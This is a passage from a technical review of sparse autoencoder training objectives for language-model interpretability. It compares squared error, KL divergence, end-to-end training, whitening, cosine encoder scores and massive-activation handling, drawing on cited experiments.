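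This seemed to show that SAEs err in directions that matter unusually much to the model. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, traced much of the gap to how the random errors were chosen. Gurnee's random errors were spread evenly over all directions, unlike real activations. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two other activations, either real ones or artificial ones with the same mean and covariance. These errors generally did about as much damage as SAE errors of the same length. The match was close at layer 6 and less consistent elsewhere.

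SAE errors are therefore roughly as harmful as ordinary differences between activations. This makes them less mysterious, but it doesn't justify using squared error, because the two kinds of random error had equal lengths and very different effects. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson et al., 2024) found only a weak correlation between the length of a random perturbation and the change in the model's loss. The effect could vary by up to three orders of magnitude with the perturbation's direction. The gradient of the loss along the perturbation generally predicted the effect better than its length did, especially for small perturbations in later layers.

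In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted linear maps to predict an SAE's error from the original activation, using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The maps explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector. Much of the error is therefore systematic, as if the SAE mostly failed to learn certain subspaces. They also restored either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the error to Gemma 2 9B. The model's loss recovered roughly in proportion to the size of the restored part, so neither part caused most of the damage.

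### KL divergence as a weighted squared error

For small errors, KL divergence is itself a squared error, with a different weight for each direction. Let $e = \hat{x} - x$ be the reconstruction error and $p$ the model's original output probabilities. A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. If the error changes the logit of token $i$ by $\delta_i$, the KL divergence is exactly

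$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln \sum_i p_i e^{\delta_i} - \sum_i p_i \delta_i$$

For small changes this is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_i p_i \delta_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i \delta_i\Big)^2\Big]$$

which is half the variance of the logit changes under the model's own probabilities. An error that raises every logit equally has no effect.

The logit changes are approximately $\delta = Je$, where the Jacobian $J$ holds the slope of each logit with respect to each coordinate of the activation. Substituting this gives

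$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} G\, e, \qquad G = J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big) J$$

Ordinary squared error is $e^{\top} e$, with the identity matrix in place of $G$. The middle matrix in $G$ is the Fisher information of the output distribution, and the two Jacobians pull it back from the logits to the activation. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *The Geometric Wall* and call the difference between the two measures an "objective-metric mismatch". They do not compute $G$ in their experiments, so they have not measured the size of the mismatch.

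The reconstruction in the opening example had an error of length 0.4. Suppose two tokens are equally likely to come next, and the gap between their logits changes by 2 for each unit the activation moves in a particular direction. If the error lies along that direction, the gap changes by 0.8. The approximation then gives a KL divergence of $0.8^2/8 = 0.080$, and the exact value is 0.078. If the error is perpendicular to that direction, the KL divergence is zero, although the squared error is still 0.16.

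$G$ depends on the activation because both the slopes and the probabilities change with each input, so a fixed reweighting of directions, such as whitening, can match $G$ only on average. The approximation also fails for large errors.

KL divergence does not necessarily remove hedging. Suppose a latent fires at strength 1 on some set of inputs, and the SAE has no other way to distinguish them. Under the weighted error, the best vector $d$ to output on those inputs is

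$$d = \big(\mathbb{E}[G]\big)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[G x]$$

If $G$ is the same for all of these inputs, it cancels, and $d$ is their mean activation, the same mixture that squared error produces. If $G$ varies, inputs on which the model is more sensitive get more weight.

For example, suppose a leash is present in 20% of the inputs on which the dog latent fires. Squared error puts 0.2 of the "leash" direction into the latent. If errors along that direction have four times the weight when a leash is present, the share rises to 0.5. If they have four times the weight when the leash is absent, the share falls to about 0.06. The incentive to mix in "leash" disappears only when the output does not depend on that direction, but then KL divergence does not penalise mixing either, so training on KL alone could leave any amount of "leash" in the latent.

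### End-to-end training

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on KL divergence directly. They insert the SAE at layer $l$, run its reconstruction through the model's later layers, and compare the resulting output probabilities $\hat{y}$ with the original ones, $y$. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the SAE learns. The loss is

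$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|z\|_1$$

where $\phi$ sets the strength of the L1 penalty.

This loss could be low even if the later layers reach the right prediction by a different route from the original model's. Braun and colleagues therefore also tested a version that compares the activations $a^{(k)}$ at every later layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|z\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\big\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\big\|_2^2$$

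Here "ds" stands for downstream, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the added term. This term measures squared error at later layers, not at the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can still leave out parts of the activation that have no effect on those layers.

The main experiments used the residual stream of GPT-2 small just before layer 6. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. Each SAE had 46,080 latents and trained on about 400 million tokens. The table compares three SAEs that raised the model's cross-entropy loss by similar amounts. A latent counts as live if it fired at least once in 500,000 tokens.

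| Training loss | L0 | Live latents | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL + downstream squared error | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The SAE trained on KL alone needed fewer than half as many active latents as the standard one. At equal L0, both end-to-end methods increased cross-entropy less than 45% as much as squared error did. Giving the standard SAE two-thirds more latents, or twice as much data, did not noticeably reduce this difference.

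We should expect training on KL to give a smaller rise in cross-entropy, since the two measure almost the same thing. Braun and colleagues argue that this is no objection, because a good explanation of a model should account for its behaviour. But an SAE can reproduce the model's behaviour without using the model's features. The SAE trained on KL alone had much larger errors at every later layer than the standard SAE, which suggests that the model was computing its predictions differently. Adding the downstream term brought these errors close to those of the standard SAE.

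The reconstructions were also much too short. Excluding the first token of each text, they averaged 31% of the original length under KL alone, 56% with the downstream term and 92% under squared error. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each layer, so shorter reconstructions reduce the L1 penalty with little harm to the output.

The best evidence that training on squared error uses latents for unimportant variation comes from layer 10. Activations there vary most along one direction, which mainly marks the first token of a text. At later positions, Braun and colleagues replaced the component along this direction with its value from an unrelated text. This changed the model's output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the next 29 directions of greatest variance. The standard SAE still reproduced this component accurately, and it had a cluster of 593 latents that pointed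 partly away from the direction, compared with two in the SAE trained with the downstream term. The 593 latents are less than 2% of the standard SAE's live latents, so this direction accounts for little of the overall difference between the SAEs.

End-to-end training took about 2 to 3.5 times as long as training with squared error, because every step also runs the later layers forwards and backwards. At layer 6 it took over 11 hours on one GPU, compared with under five for squared error.

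### Does end-to-end training reduce splitting?

If squared error causes splitting by rewarding distinctions that the model does not use, training on the output should reduce splitting. To test this, Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour in the same SAE, because latents that have split from a single feature tend to point in similar directions. The average similarity was higher in the standard SAE than in either end-to-end SAE, by 0.166 for the one trained on KL alone and 0.04 for the one trained on KL with the downstream term. Both differences are well outside sampling error, and Braun and colleagues read them as signs of more splitting under squared error.

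Some of the latents support this reading. The standard SAE had separate latents for "by" in contexts such as "led by", "killed by" and "Directed by". The corresponding latents in the SAE with the downstream term each fired on "by" or "from" across a broad range of contexts. In another region of a map of the latents, the standard SAE had 67 latents that promoted words for starting a new sentence, such as "However" and "Finally", and the end-to-end SAE had three. But training on the output redistributed latents as well as merging them. In a region for the marker that separates documents, the end-to-end SAE had 48 latents and the standard SAE had two.

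Sparsity does not explain the difference in similarity, because the standard SAE had the highest L0 of the three and splitting is usually more common at a low L0. Cosine similarity is an unreliable measure of splitting. Within each type of SAE, those with fewer live latents had more similar directions, but we would expect the opposite if similarity came from dividing features among more latents. Latents can also be similar because they share a component, as the 593 latents at layer 10 did. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same kind of similarity as evidence of a different fault, in which several latents represent the same information, and measures splitting with the first-letter probe instead.

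The larger difference, for KL alone, may have a simpler cause than reduced splitting. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that KL training spreads latents more evenly over all directions, including those that activations rarely use. Such latents would be closer to perpendicular even if splitting did not change. The smaller difference, for the downstream version, is better evidence of reduced splitting because those latents are more similar to the standard ones. But we cannot work out from a difference of 0.04 how many features stopped splitting.

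The SAEs trained on KL alone also learned quite different latents when Braun and colleagues changed the random seed. The latents were much more stable under squared error and under KL with the downstream term. We would expect this instability from the Fisher approximation, since the reconstruction can take any value along directions with no weight in $G$ without changing the loss. If two runs explain the same layer with different latents, they cannot both have found the model's features. But stable latents can be wrong too, because hedging produces the same mixture every time.

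Lee and Heimersheim tested whether latents from end-to-end training affect the model's output more than standard latents do. They took latents that were inactive on a text, added their decoder directions to the activations, and measured the change in the output. Among SAEs with an L0 of about 30, the latents trained on KL alone had the least effect. Standard latents had somewhat more effect than those from the downstream version when the added vector was short. This is surprising, because end-to-end training is designed to find the directions that matter most. But Lee and Heimersheim note that comparing at equal L0 may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0.

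Lee and Heimersheim also lengthened the reconstruction errors of these SAEs step by step. For end-to-end SAEs, the KL divergence stayed low until the error reached a length of about 50, then rose sharply. The average distance between two real activations at this layer is about 82. End-to-end training had therefore found large errors that the model tolerates, which is different from finding the directions the model uses.

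Automated scores measured how well a written description predicts a latent's activity. At similar L0, the downstream version and the standard SAE scored about the same in all three layers tested. At similar cross-entropy, the downstream version scored higher in two of the three, but it also had far fewer active latents in those two layers, so sparsity may explain the higher scores.

### A short finetune at the end

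Much of the benefit to the model's predictions is available at a fraction of the cost. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trains on squared error almost to the end and then switches to a combined loss:

1. Train the SAE on squared error as usual, typically for 250 million to 5 billion tokens.
2. For the last 25 million tokens, insert the SAE into the model and measure both the squared error and the KL divergence of each batch.
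3. Set $\alpha = \text{MSE}/\text{KL}$ for that batch and minimise
$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big)$$
4. Start from a low learning rate and reduce it steadily to zero.

If a batch has a squared error of 200 and a KL divergence of 0.4, then $\alpha$ is 500, both terms equal 200, and so does the total. The loss therefore keeps its original scale, and any sparsity penalty keeps its balance with the reconstruction term. Without this rule, someone would have to tune $\alpha$ for each model and layer, because the ratio of the two losses ranged from 50 to 1,000. The training code has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes gradients, because otherwise the second term would always equal the first and add nothing new. With $\alpha$ held constant, a 1% cut in KL divergence lowers the loss as much as a 1% cut in squared error.

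For small errors, the combined loss weights directions by the identity matrix plus a multiple of $G$, so every direction keeps some weight and those that affect the output get more. In a separate test, finetuning on KL alone gave nearly the same validation loss as finetuning on the combined loss, but a much larger squared error.

The finetune cut the rise in cross-entropy by 20–50%. Karvonen compared it with full end-to-end training, which uses KL plus squared error from the start. The comparison used TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, each trained on 500 million tokens in total. The finetune matched or beat full end-to-end training at $k = 40$, 80 and 160, in about half the time. At $k = 20$ it did worse and had not converged. At $k = 160$, squared error alone did about as well as full end-to-end training.

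The savings can be much larger when someone trains several SAEs at once. Training with squared error requires only stored activations, which many SAEs can share, and the language model can stop at the layer of interest. Karvonen estimates that full end-to-end training of six SAEs at a middle layer could require up to 48 times as much language model computation.

Such a short finetune can work because it corrects a simple error. Karvonen also tried low-rank adapters, which leave a weight matrix fixed and add the product of two thin matrices to it. Rank-2 adapters on the SAE gave more than half the benefit of the full finetune, although they can change each matrix's output only within a two-dimensional space. A small correction applied after the SAE, either linear or with one hidden layer, gave about 60% of the benefit. Adding this correction to the finetuned SAE helped very little, so the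 methods seem to fix the same error.

If most of the fall in cross-entropy comes from a correction in a few dimensions, most latents may still represent the same things after the finetune, even when the fall is large. Latents that hedged or absorbed before the finetune could continue to do so.

The finetune had mixed results on SAEBench. ReLU SAEs improved on sparse probing and on RAVEL, which tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without altering others. They got worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. The changes in TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent, with gains on the spurious-correlation test and losses on RAVEL. ReLU SAEs may have had more room to improve because they reconstruct less accurately and suffer from shrinkage.

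### Absorption in fully end-to-end SAEs

Karvonen also ran SAEBench on the SAEs trained end to end from the start. They had similar cross-entropy to the finetuned SAEs but scored notably worse on absorption, RAVEL and two tests of how well latents isolate a concept. This counts against the idea that absorption comes from computing the loss on activations instead of outputs, and is consistent with the earlier argument that changing the distance measure need not reduce absorption.

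Karvonen suspects that the order of the data is partly responsible. Standard training mixes activations from many texts in each batch, but end-to-end training cannot, because the later layers need the whole text to compute the output. Each batch therefore contains long runs of related tokens, and in this experiment each batch was a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. An SAE might learn worse latents from such batches whatever loss function it was trained with.

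But Karvonen trained the squared-error SAEs on the same data in the same order, also one sequence at a time. So the lack of shuffling can explain the gap only if it harms KL training more than squared-error training.

Karvonen finetuned TopK SAEs with batches of 2 and of 32 sequences and found only minor differences on SAEBench. This suggests that correlated batches do little harm during a finetune. It is weaker evidence about full training, because these SAEs had already learned their latents from shuffled activations. Karvonen proposes varying the batch size in full end-to-end training, which would be a better test.

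KL divergence could also encourage absorption directly. When a parent feature varies in strength, the absorbing latent adds the wrong amount of the parent's direction. Squared error always penalises this, but KL divergence does so only if the model's predictions depend on that direction. The first letter of a word seldom affects what comes next, so an SAE trained on KL can misrepresent "starts with S" with little increase in its loss. Karvonen's SAEs kept squared error in their loss, which would weaken this effect. The first-letter test may also underrate SAEs trained on outputs, because it tests a feature that has little effect on their loss. An absorption test built on features that strongly affect predictions could separate these possibilities.

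No end-to-end work from 2026 appears to report absorption or splitting. Recent attempts to reduce them, such as the penalty that Jin and colleagues compute across a batch, do not train on the model's output.

### Using gradients to choose latents

Olmo and colleagues keep squared error as the loss but use the model's gradients to decide which latents fire. Their gradient SAE, or g-SAE, selects the $k$ latents with the highest values of

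$$z_i + \beta\, z_i\, \big|d_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}\big|$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}$ is the language model's own loss. The second term estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were silent. With $\beta = 100{,}000$, the value in their experiments, a latent with an activation of 1 and a slope of 0.00005 scores 6. It beats a latent with an activation of 3 and no effect on the loss. The selected latents then keep their ordinary activations.

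On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, g-SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and raised the model's loss slightly less. At an L0 of 32, 34% of their latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for end-to-end training. When Olmo and colleagues added a latent's direction to the activations, the tokens it promotes gained on average more than five times as much probability as with TopK, mostly because fewer g-SAE latents had no effect. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, chose not to use this steering test because it departs from recommended practice.

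The selection rule also complicates interpretation because it can choose different latents for two identical activations if different tokens follow them. The model's loss depends on which token actually comes next, so the gradient carries information that the activation does not contain.

### Adapting the model to the SAE

Chen and colleagues leave the SAE unchanged and adjust the language model instead. They insert a trained SAE, add low-rank adapters to the model's layers, and train only the adapters to reduce the KL divergence from the original model. With 15 million tokens of training, this closed 30–55% of the cross-entropy gap for Gemma Scope SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, it took 12 hours to reach a loss that took end-to-end training 243 hours. The advantage was smaller on Llama 3.2 1B, where end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss. Adapting only the layer after the SAE gave 88%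 of the improvement from adapting all the later layers.

The method is a useful control for the other results in this section. It reduces the cross-entropy gap by about as much as Karvonen's finetune, but every latent keeps the same encoder and decoder directions. Cross-entropy can therefore fall a lot without any improvement in what the SAE has learned. Absorption on SAEBench barely changed, at 0.210 with adapters and 0.205 without. The sparse probing score with a single latent rose from 0.732 to 0.760, which was possible because the adapters in that test also covered layers before the SAE and so changed the activations it received. Anyone who wants to explain the original model may not accept such changes.

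### Predicting what a component does

A transcoder predicts a component's output from its input, where an SAE reconstructs a single activation. The component is usually an MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. A transcoder has the same encoder, sparsity limit and decoder as an SAE, and it usually trains on squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) - b_{\text{dec}}\big\|_2^2$$

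The loss does not depend on the model's final predictions, but it does depend on a computation that the model performs.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. It also tested skip transcoders, which add a linear map $W_{\text{skip}}x$ so that the latents need not reproduce the linear part of the computation. On Pythia-160m, with about 33,000 latents and $k = 32$, a language model had to predict from a description whether a latent would fire. It was right 70.2% of the time for SAEs, 78.7% for transcoders and 80.9% for skip transcoders. Pythia's cross-entropy rose by 1.10%, 1.23% and 0.73% respectively, so only skip transcoders also had a smaller increase than SAEs.

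Paulo and colleagues found that absorption occurred at similar but noisy rates in all three designs, and concluded that transcoders "can exhibit it just as much as SAEs". We would expect this if absorption comes from the limit on active latents, which all three designs share.

Transcoders seem better at finding the directions that an MLP uses. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested this on a small language model trained on children's stories, built so that only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP could be active at once. Each MLP output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, and the neurons are much easier to interpret than ordinary ones. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the same MLP, each with 8,192 latents and $k = 8$, and matched every neuron's output vector to the closest decoder direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the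 transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder's squared error was also 3.8 times lower. The transcoder also recovered the vectors better at $k = 4$ and $k = 16$, and in BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions.

Both methods minimised squared error on the same output, so the distance measure cannot explain the difference. The SAE must infer which neurons were active from their summed output alone, while the transcoder receives the input that determined which were active. However, the test favours transcoders because this MLP has the same form as a transcoder, so a transcoder could copy it exactly. In an ordinary model, many more neurons are active at once and each may respond to several unrelated things, so a transcoder with a few active latents can only approximate the computation.

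## Changing how errors in the activations are weighted

Training on the model's output requires running its later layers at every step. A cheaper option is to keep comparing activations but change how much each error counts. With $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the error, losses of this kind have the form

$$\mathcal{L} = w(x)\; e^{\top} A\, e$$

The matrix $A$ sets the weight of each direction, and the number $w(x)$ sets the weight of each token. Ordinary squared error uses the identity matrix and a weight of 1. For small errors, KL divergence also has this form, with a matrix that depends on the input.

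Changing the weights leaves some failures in place, for reasons given earlier. An SAE can absorb a parent feature with zero error, which stays zero under any weights. Hedging also remains when $A$ is fixed, because the mean of a set of inputs is still the best single vector to output for them.

In a toy case, weighting tokens differently can change how much of a child feature a hedged latent includes. Suppose a latent fires whenever a parent feature is present, the child is present on 20% of those inputs, and both features have strength 1. With squared error, the latent includes 0.2 of the child. Activations with both features have a squared length of 2 instead of 1, so dividing each token's loss by the squared length of its activation halves the weight of those tokens. The latent then includes only $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$ of the child. In a real activation, many other features contribute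 to the length, so adding the child hardly changes the weight, and the amount stays close to 0.2.

### Whitening

Whitening rescales activations so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated. If the activations have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $C$, the whitened activation is $C^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$. The squared error between a whitened activation and its whitened reconstruction is

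$$\big\|C^{-1/2}(x - \hat{x})\big\|_2^2 = (x - \hat{x})^{\top} C^{-1} (x - \hat{x})$$

The right-hand side is the squared Mahalanobis distance, so squared error on whitened data is Mahalanobis error on the original data, with $A = C^{-1}$.

If two directions have variances of 100 and 1, leaving 10% of the first direction's variance unexplained adds 10 to the average squared error, while losing the second direction entirely adds only 1. Whitening divides each squared error by the variance of its direction, so the same two faults add 0.1 and 1. Whitening helps if the model relies on the low-variance direction, but it wastes latents if that direction is noise.

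In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) tested whitening on SAEs but did not train on Mahalanobis error. Their SAEs encode and decode whitened activations, and they apply the sparsity pressure in the whitened space. They then undo the whitening and compute ordinary squared error against the original activation, so their method changes the sparsity pressure but not the distance used to measure error.

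If decoder directions have unit length in the whitened space, a latent activation of 1 moves the final reconstruction by 10 along the first direction in the example and by 1 along the second. The L1 penalty per unit of reconstruction is therefore a tenth as large along the first, high-variance direction. TopK ranks latents by the size of their contributions relative to the usual variation in that direction, so it selects latents for low-variance directions more often than it would without whitening.

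Sarawatula and Klindt trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with and without whitening, for 500 million tokens each. The table gives averages over all settings, and higher is better throughout.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
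| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Targeted probe perturbation tests whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier. Whitened ReLU and TopK SAEs both lost some reconstruction quality and gained about 5 points on sparse probing. The last two measures improved clearly only for ReLU SAEs, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below ordinary TopK SAEs.

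Both ReLU versions used the same penalty coefficients, but whitening changes the units of the penalty, so the number of active latents probably changed too. This weakens the comparison, and L0 was not reported. The TopK comparison holds L0 at 80 or 160, so its gain in sparse probing is the most reliable result in the table. The five measures did not include absorption.

Sarawatula and Klindt explain the gains with a simulation of two sparse features mixed in two dimensions. They scored every pair of candidate directions on a fine grid and found that the sparsest representation lined up with the true features only with whitening. However, this setup is unusually favorable to whitening, because whitening makes the directions of two independent features perpendicular. No transformation can do that for thousands of features in a space with fewer dimensions than features, which is the case SAEs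 are designed for.

### Long activations and the encoder's score

Squared error also weights tokens unequally. Suppose two activations have lengths of 10 and 100, and the SAE misses each by 10% of its length. The squared errors are 1 and 100. But many language models divide each activation by its length before passing it to a layer, a step called RMSNorm, so the length has little effect on later computation.

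Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, compared how much the direction and the length of activations affect the output of Qwen3-8B. They swapped either the directions or the lengths between random pairs of tokens. At layer 18, swapping directions changed the output 219 times as much as swapping lengths, measured by KL divergence.

The encoder depends on length in the same way as the loss. It scores each latent with a dot product, which equals the length of the encoder direction times the length of the activation times the cosine of the angle between them. Under BatchTopK, tokens with long activations therefore take more than their share of the places in a batch. Naihin and Stambler replaced the dot product with

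$$s_i = e^{b}\,\|x\|^{a} \cos(x, w_i) + b_{\text{enc},i}$$

where $w_i$ is the encoder direction and $x$ is the activation after subtracting the decoder's offset. With $a = 0$ the score depends on direction alone, apart from the fixed offset. With $a = 1$ it is an ordinary dot product with a unit-length encoder direction, up to a constant scale. Training chooses $a$, either once for the whole SAE or separately for each latent. The loss remains squared error.

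The scores were compared on layer 18 using BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and $k = 80$, each trained on 500 million tokens. The reconstruction and probing figures are averages over three seeds.

| Measure | Standard score | One learned exponent | An exponent per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Latents that a written description predicts | 20.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |
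| Learned $a$ | none | 0.26 | 0.08 on average |

No latent learned an exponent above 0.5. The probing gain is large for SAEs that reconstruct equally well, but much of it comes from two tasks. The best single latent's score rose from 0.644 to 0.992 for telling natural languages apart, and from 0.515 to 0.813 for programming languages. Without those tasks, the gain is still 9.1 points. Individual latents did not become easier to describe.

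The standard encoder might do worse only because long activations dominate the gradient of the squared error. To test this, Naihin and Stambler kept the standard encoder and divided each token's loss by the length of its activation or by the squared length. In the example above, dividing by the squared length gives both tokens an error of 0.01. After 50 million tokens of training, the sparse probing score rose from 0.530 to 0.532 with division by length and to 0.536 with division by squared length. The new encoder, trained with ordinary squared error, reached 0.648. Dividing by squared length closed only about 5% of the gap, which is direct evidence against squared error as the cause of this fault.

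A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Naihin and Stambler took trained SAEs and changed only the score used to read them:

| SAE trained with | Read with | Variance explained | Sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard score | Standard score | 0.709 | 0.694 |
| Standard score | Cosine score | 0.599 | 0.763 |
| Cosine score | Cosine score | 0.707 | 0.766 |
| Cosine score | Standard score | 0.612 | 0.698 |

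Probing results depended on the score used to read the SAE, whichever score it was trained with. This complicates the paper's claim that the standard SAE never learns many of the useful latents. That claim rests on a comparison of the two 500-million-token SAEs, which share 8,661 latents. When probes could use only the shared latents, the gap fell from 14.9 points to 2.0, so most of the advantage seemed to come from latents that only the cosine-scored SAE had. But if a standard SAE probes almost as well when read with the cosine score, its weights must already contain much of the missing information. The two experiments used different amounts of training, which may explain part of the disagreement.

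The paper's absolute scores vary between experiments. The standard SAE scores 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731 in three experiments that use the same model, layer, width, $k$ and 50 million training tokens. The cosine-scored SAE scores 7 to 12 points higher in each, so the direction of the effect is consistent, but its size is uncertain.

On the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, the standard SAE's variance explained was −184, compared with 0.33 and 0.25 for the cosine-scored SAEs. The standard SAE's reconstructions of these activations were 9.5 times as long as the activations themselves. Naihin and Stambler explain that they divided the error on these tokens by the variance within that quarter, which is small. But for −184 to fit with the SAE's overall variance explained of 0.770, the variance within the quarter would have to be less than 1/200 of the overall variance. Reconstructions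 that long would also push the overall variance explained far below zero. The quarter and overall figures probably come from different samples of tokens or different ways of averaging. Another group's SAE gave −136 on the same test, so standard SAEs seem to fail on long activations, but the size of the failure is unclear.

The advantage also depends on how the SAE chooses latents. Under ordinary TopK, the length of an activation multiplies all of a token's scores equally, so it cannot change their order. The new score's gain was smaller with TopK, about 7 points with one learned exponent, although 92% of the standard SAE's latents were dead. Part of the remaining gain seems to come from giving encoder directions equal length, since otherwise a few latents with long encoder directions can fill most of the top k places.

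Keeping length information sometimes helps. On a test of sentiment in product reviews, the standard SAE scored 0.915 and the version with an exponent per latent scored 0.880. The evidence for cosine scoring is also weaker in the deep layers of Pythia and Falcon models, which use LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation. Naihin and Stambler tested whether the cosine or the dot product better predicts how much the output changes when a latent's direction is removed. In Pythia-2.8B, the cosine was the better predictor for nearly all latents at layer 8 but for only 40% at layer 24. On Gemma 2 2B, which uses RMSNorm, the probing gain was only 3.4 points.

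Naihin and Stambler also tried a loss that compares activations after normalisation. If the normalisation only divides by length, the squared error becomes $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between activation and reconstruction, so length no longer matters. With this loss, the learned exponent fell to about −0.4, so longer activations received lower scores. This shows that the ordinary loss is one reason the encoder retains some dependence on length, since the decoder has to rebuild activations at full size. They report no probing score for this variant, so we cannot say whether it improves the latents.

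For SAEs on vision models, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues proposed *MonoLoss* (2026), a training objective meant to make each latent represent one concept. Naihin and Stambler cite it as changing the shape of the loss but not the encoder's score.

### Massive activations

In many language models, a few activation coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. These massive activations help attention heads settle on a token when there is nothing useful to attend to. They are also so large that most of the variance in the data lies along one direction, the first principal component.

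Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this direction's share in the middle layers of ten models and found between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Call the share $w_1$, and call everything outside the direction the content. The fraction of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained then splits into two parts:

$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1\, U_{\text{first}} + (1 - w_1)\, U_{\text{content}}$$

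Trained SAEs reconstruct the first direction almost perfectly, so $U_{\text{total}}$ is close to $(1 - w_1)\,U_{\text{content}}$. In Qwen 2.5 7B, where $w_1 \approx 0.999$, one SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance, which is the usual measure, but left 33% of the content unexplained.

Massive activations cause problems for variance explained as a measure, and they also harm the SAE itself. On tokens that have them, standard SAEs for three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with the first component. Those latents differ from one training run to the next. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one raised the model's loss. Across the five most affected models, the average number of top-50 latents with no close match in another run ranged from 43.5 to 48, compared with 19 to 27 for 50 latents chosen at random.

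To see how this happens, suppose an activation is $a v$, where $v$ is the dominant direction, and let $u$ be any direction perpendicular to it. Two latents can have the decoder directions

$$d_1 = \tfrac12 v + \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} u, \qquad d_2 = \tfrac12 v - \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} u$$

If both latents fire at strength $a$, their $u$ parts cancel and their sum is exactly $a v$. A single latent along $v$ can also reconstruct the activation with zero squared error, and TopK allows either solution as long as $k$ is large enough to fit the extra latent. Since $u$ can be any perpendicular direction, there are infinitely many such pairs, and each training run can learn a different one. Removing one latent of a pair breaks the cancellation and leaves a squared error of $a^2$, so the latent looks very important to the model, even though three quarters of that error is along $u$, which has nothing to do with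 the activation.

Replacing MSE with another distance would not favor either solution, because both reconstruct the activation exactly. An L1 penalty favors the single latent, because its activation is $a$ while the pair's activations total $2a$. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred across runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 went from 64.0 to 63.5 and the content error hardly changed. The L1 penalty therefore remedies this fault, although it also encourages absorption.

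Their main proposal is to subtract each activation's component along the dominant direction (the first principal component), train the SAE on what remains and add the component back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred across runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction error on the content also fell. Qwen 2.5 7B had the largest drop, at 33.9%, while the drops in the other models ranged from 0.8% to 4.9%. Part of this gain comes from storing one extra number per token. With 63 active latents instead of 64 to compensate, the SAE kept nearly all of the gain in Qwen and 68–80% of it in three other models.

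By the end of training, errors along the dominant direction made up less than 0.3% of the total, so almost all of the loss came from errors in content. The lasting damage seems to come from the latents that the SAE uses for the dominant direction. This limits reweighting, because giving less weight to a direction that the SAE already reconstructs exactly would not by itself free those latents.

Whitening the same Qwen activations reduced the error on content by 39.4%, close to the 37.6% reduction from removing the component. But whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times the standard SAE's, while removing the component lowered it.

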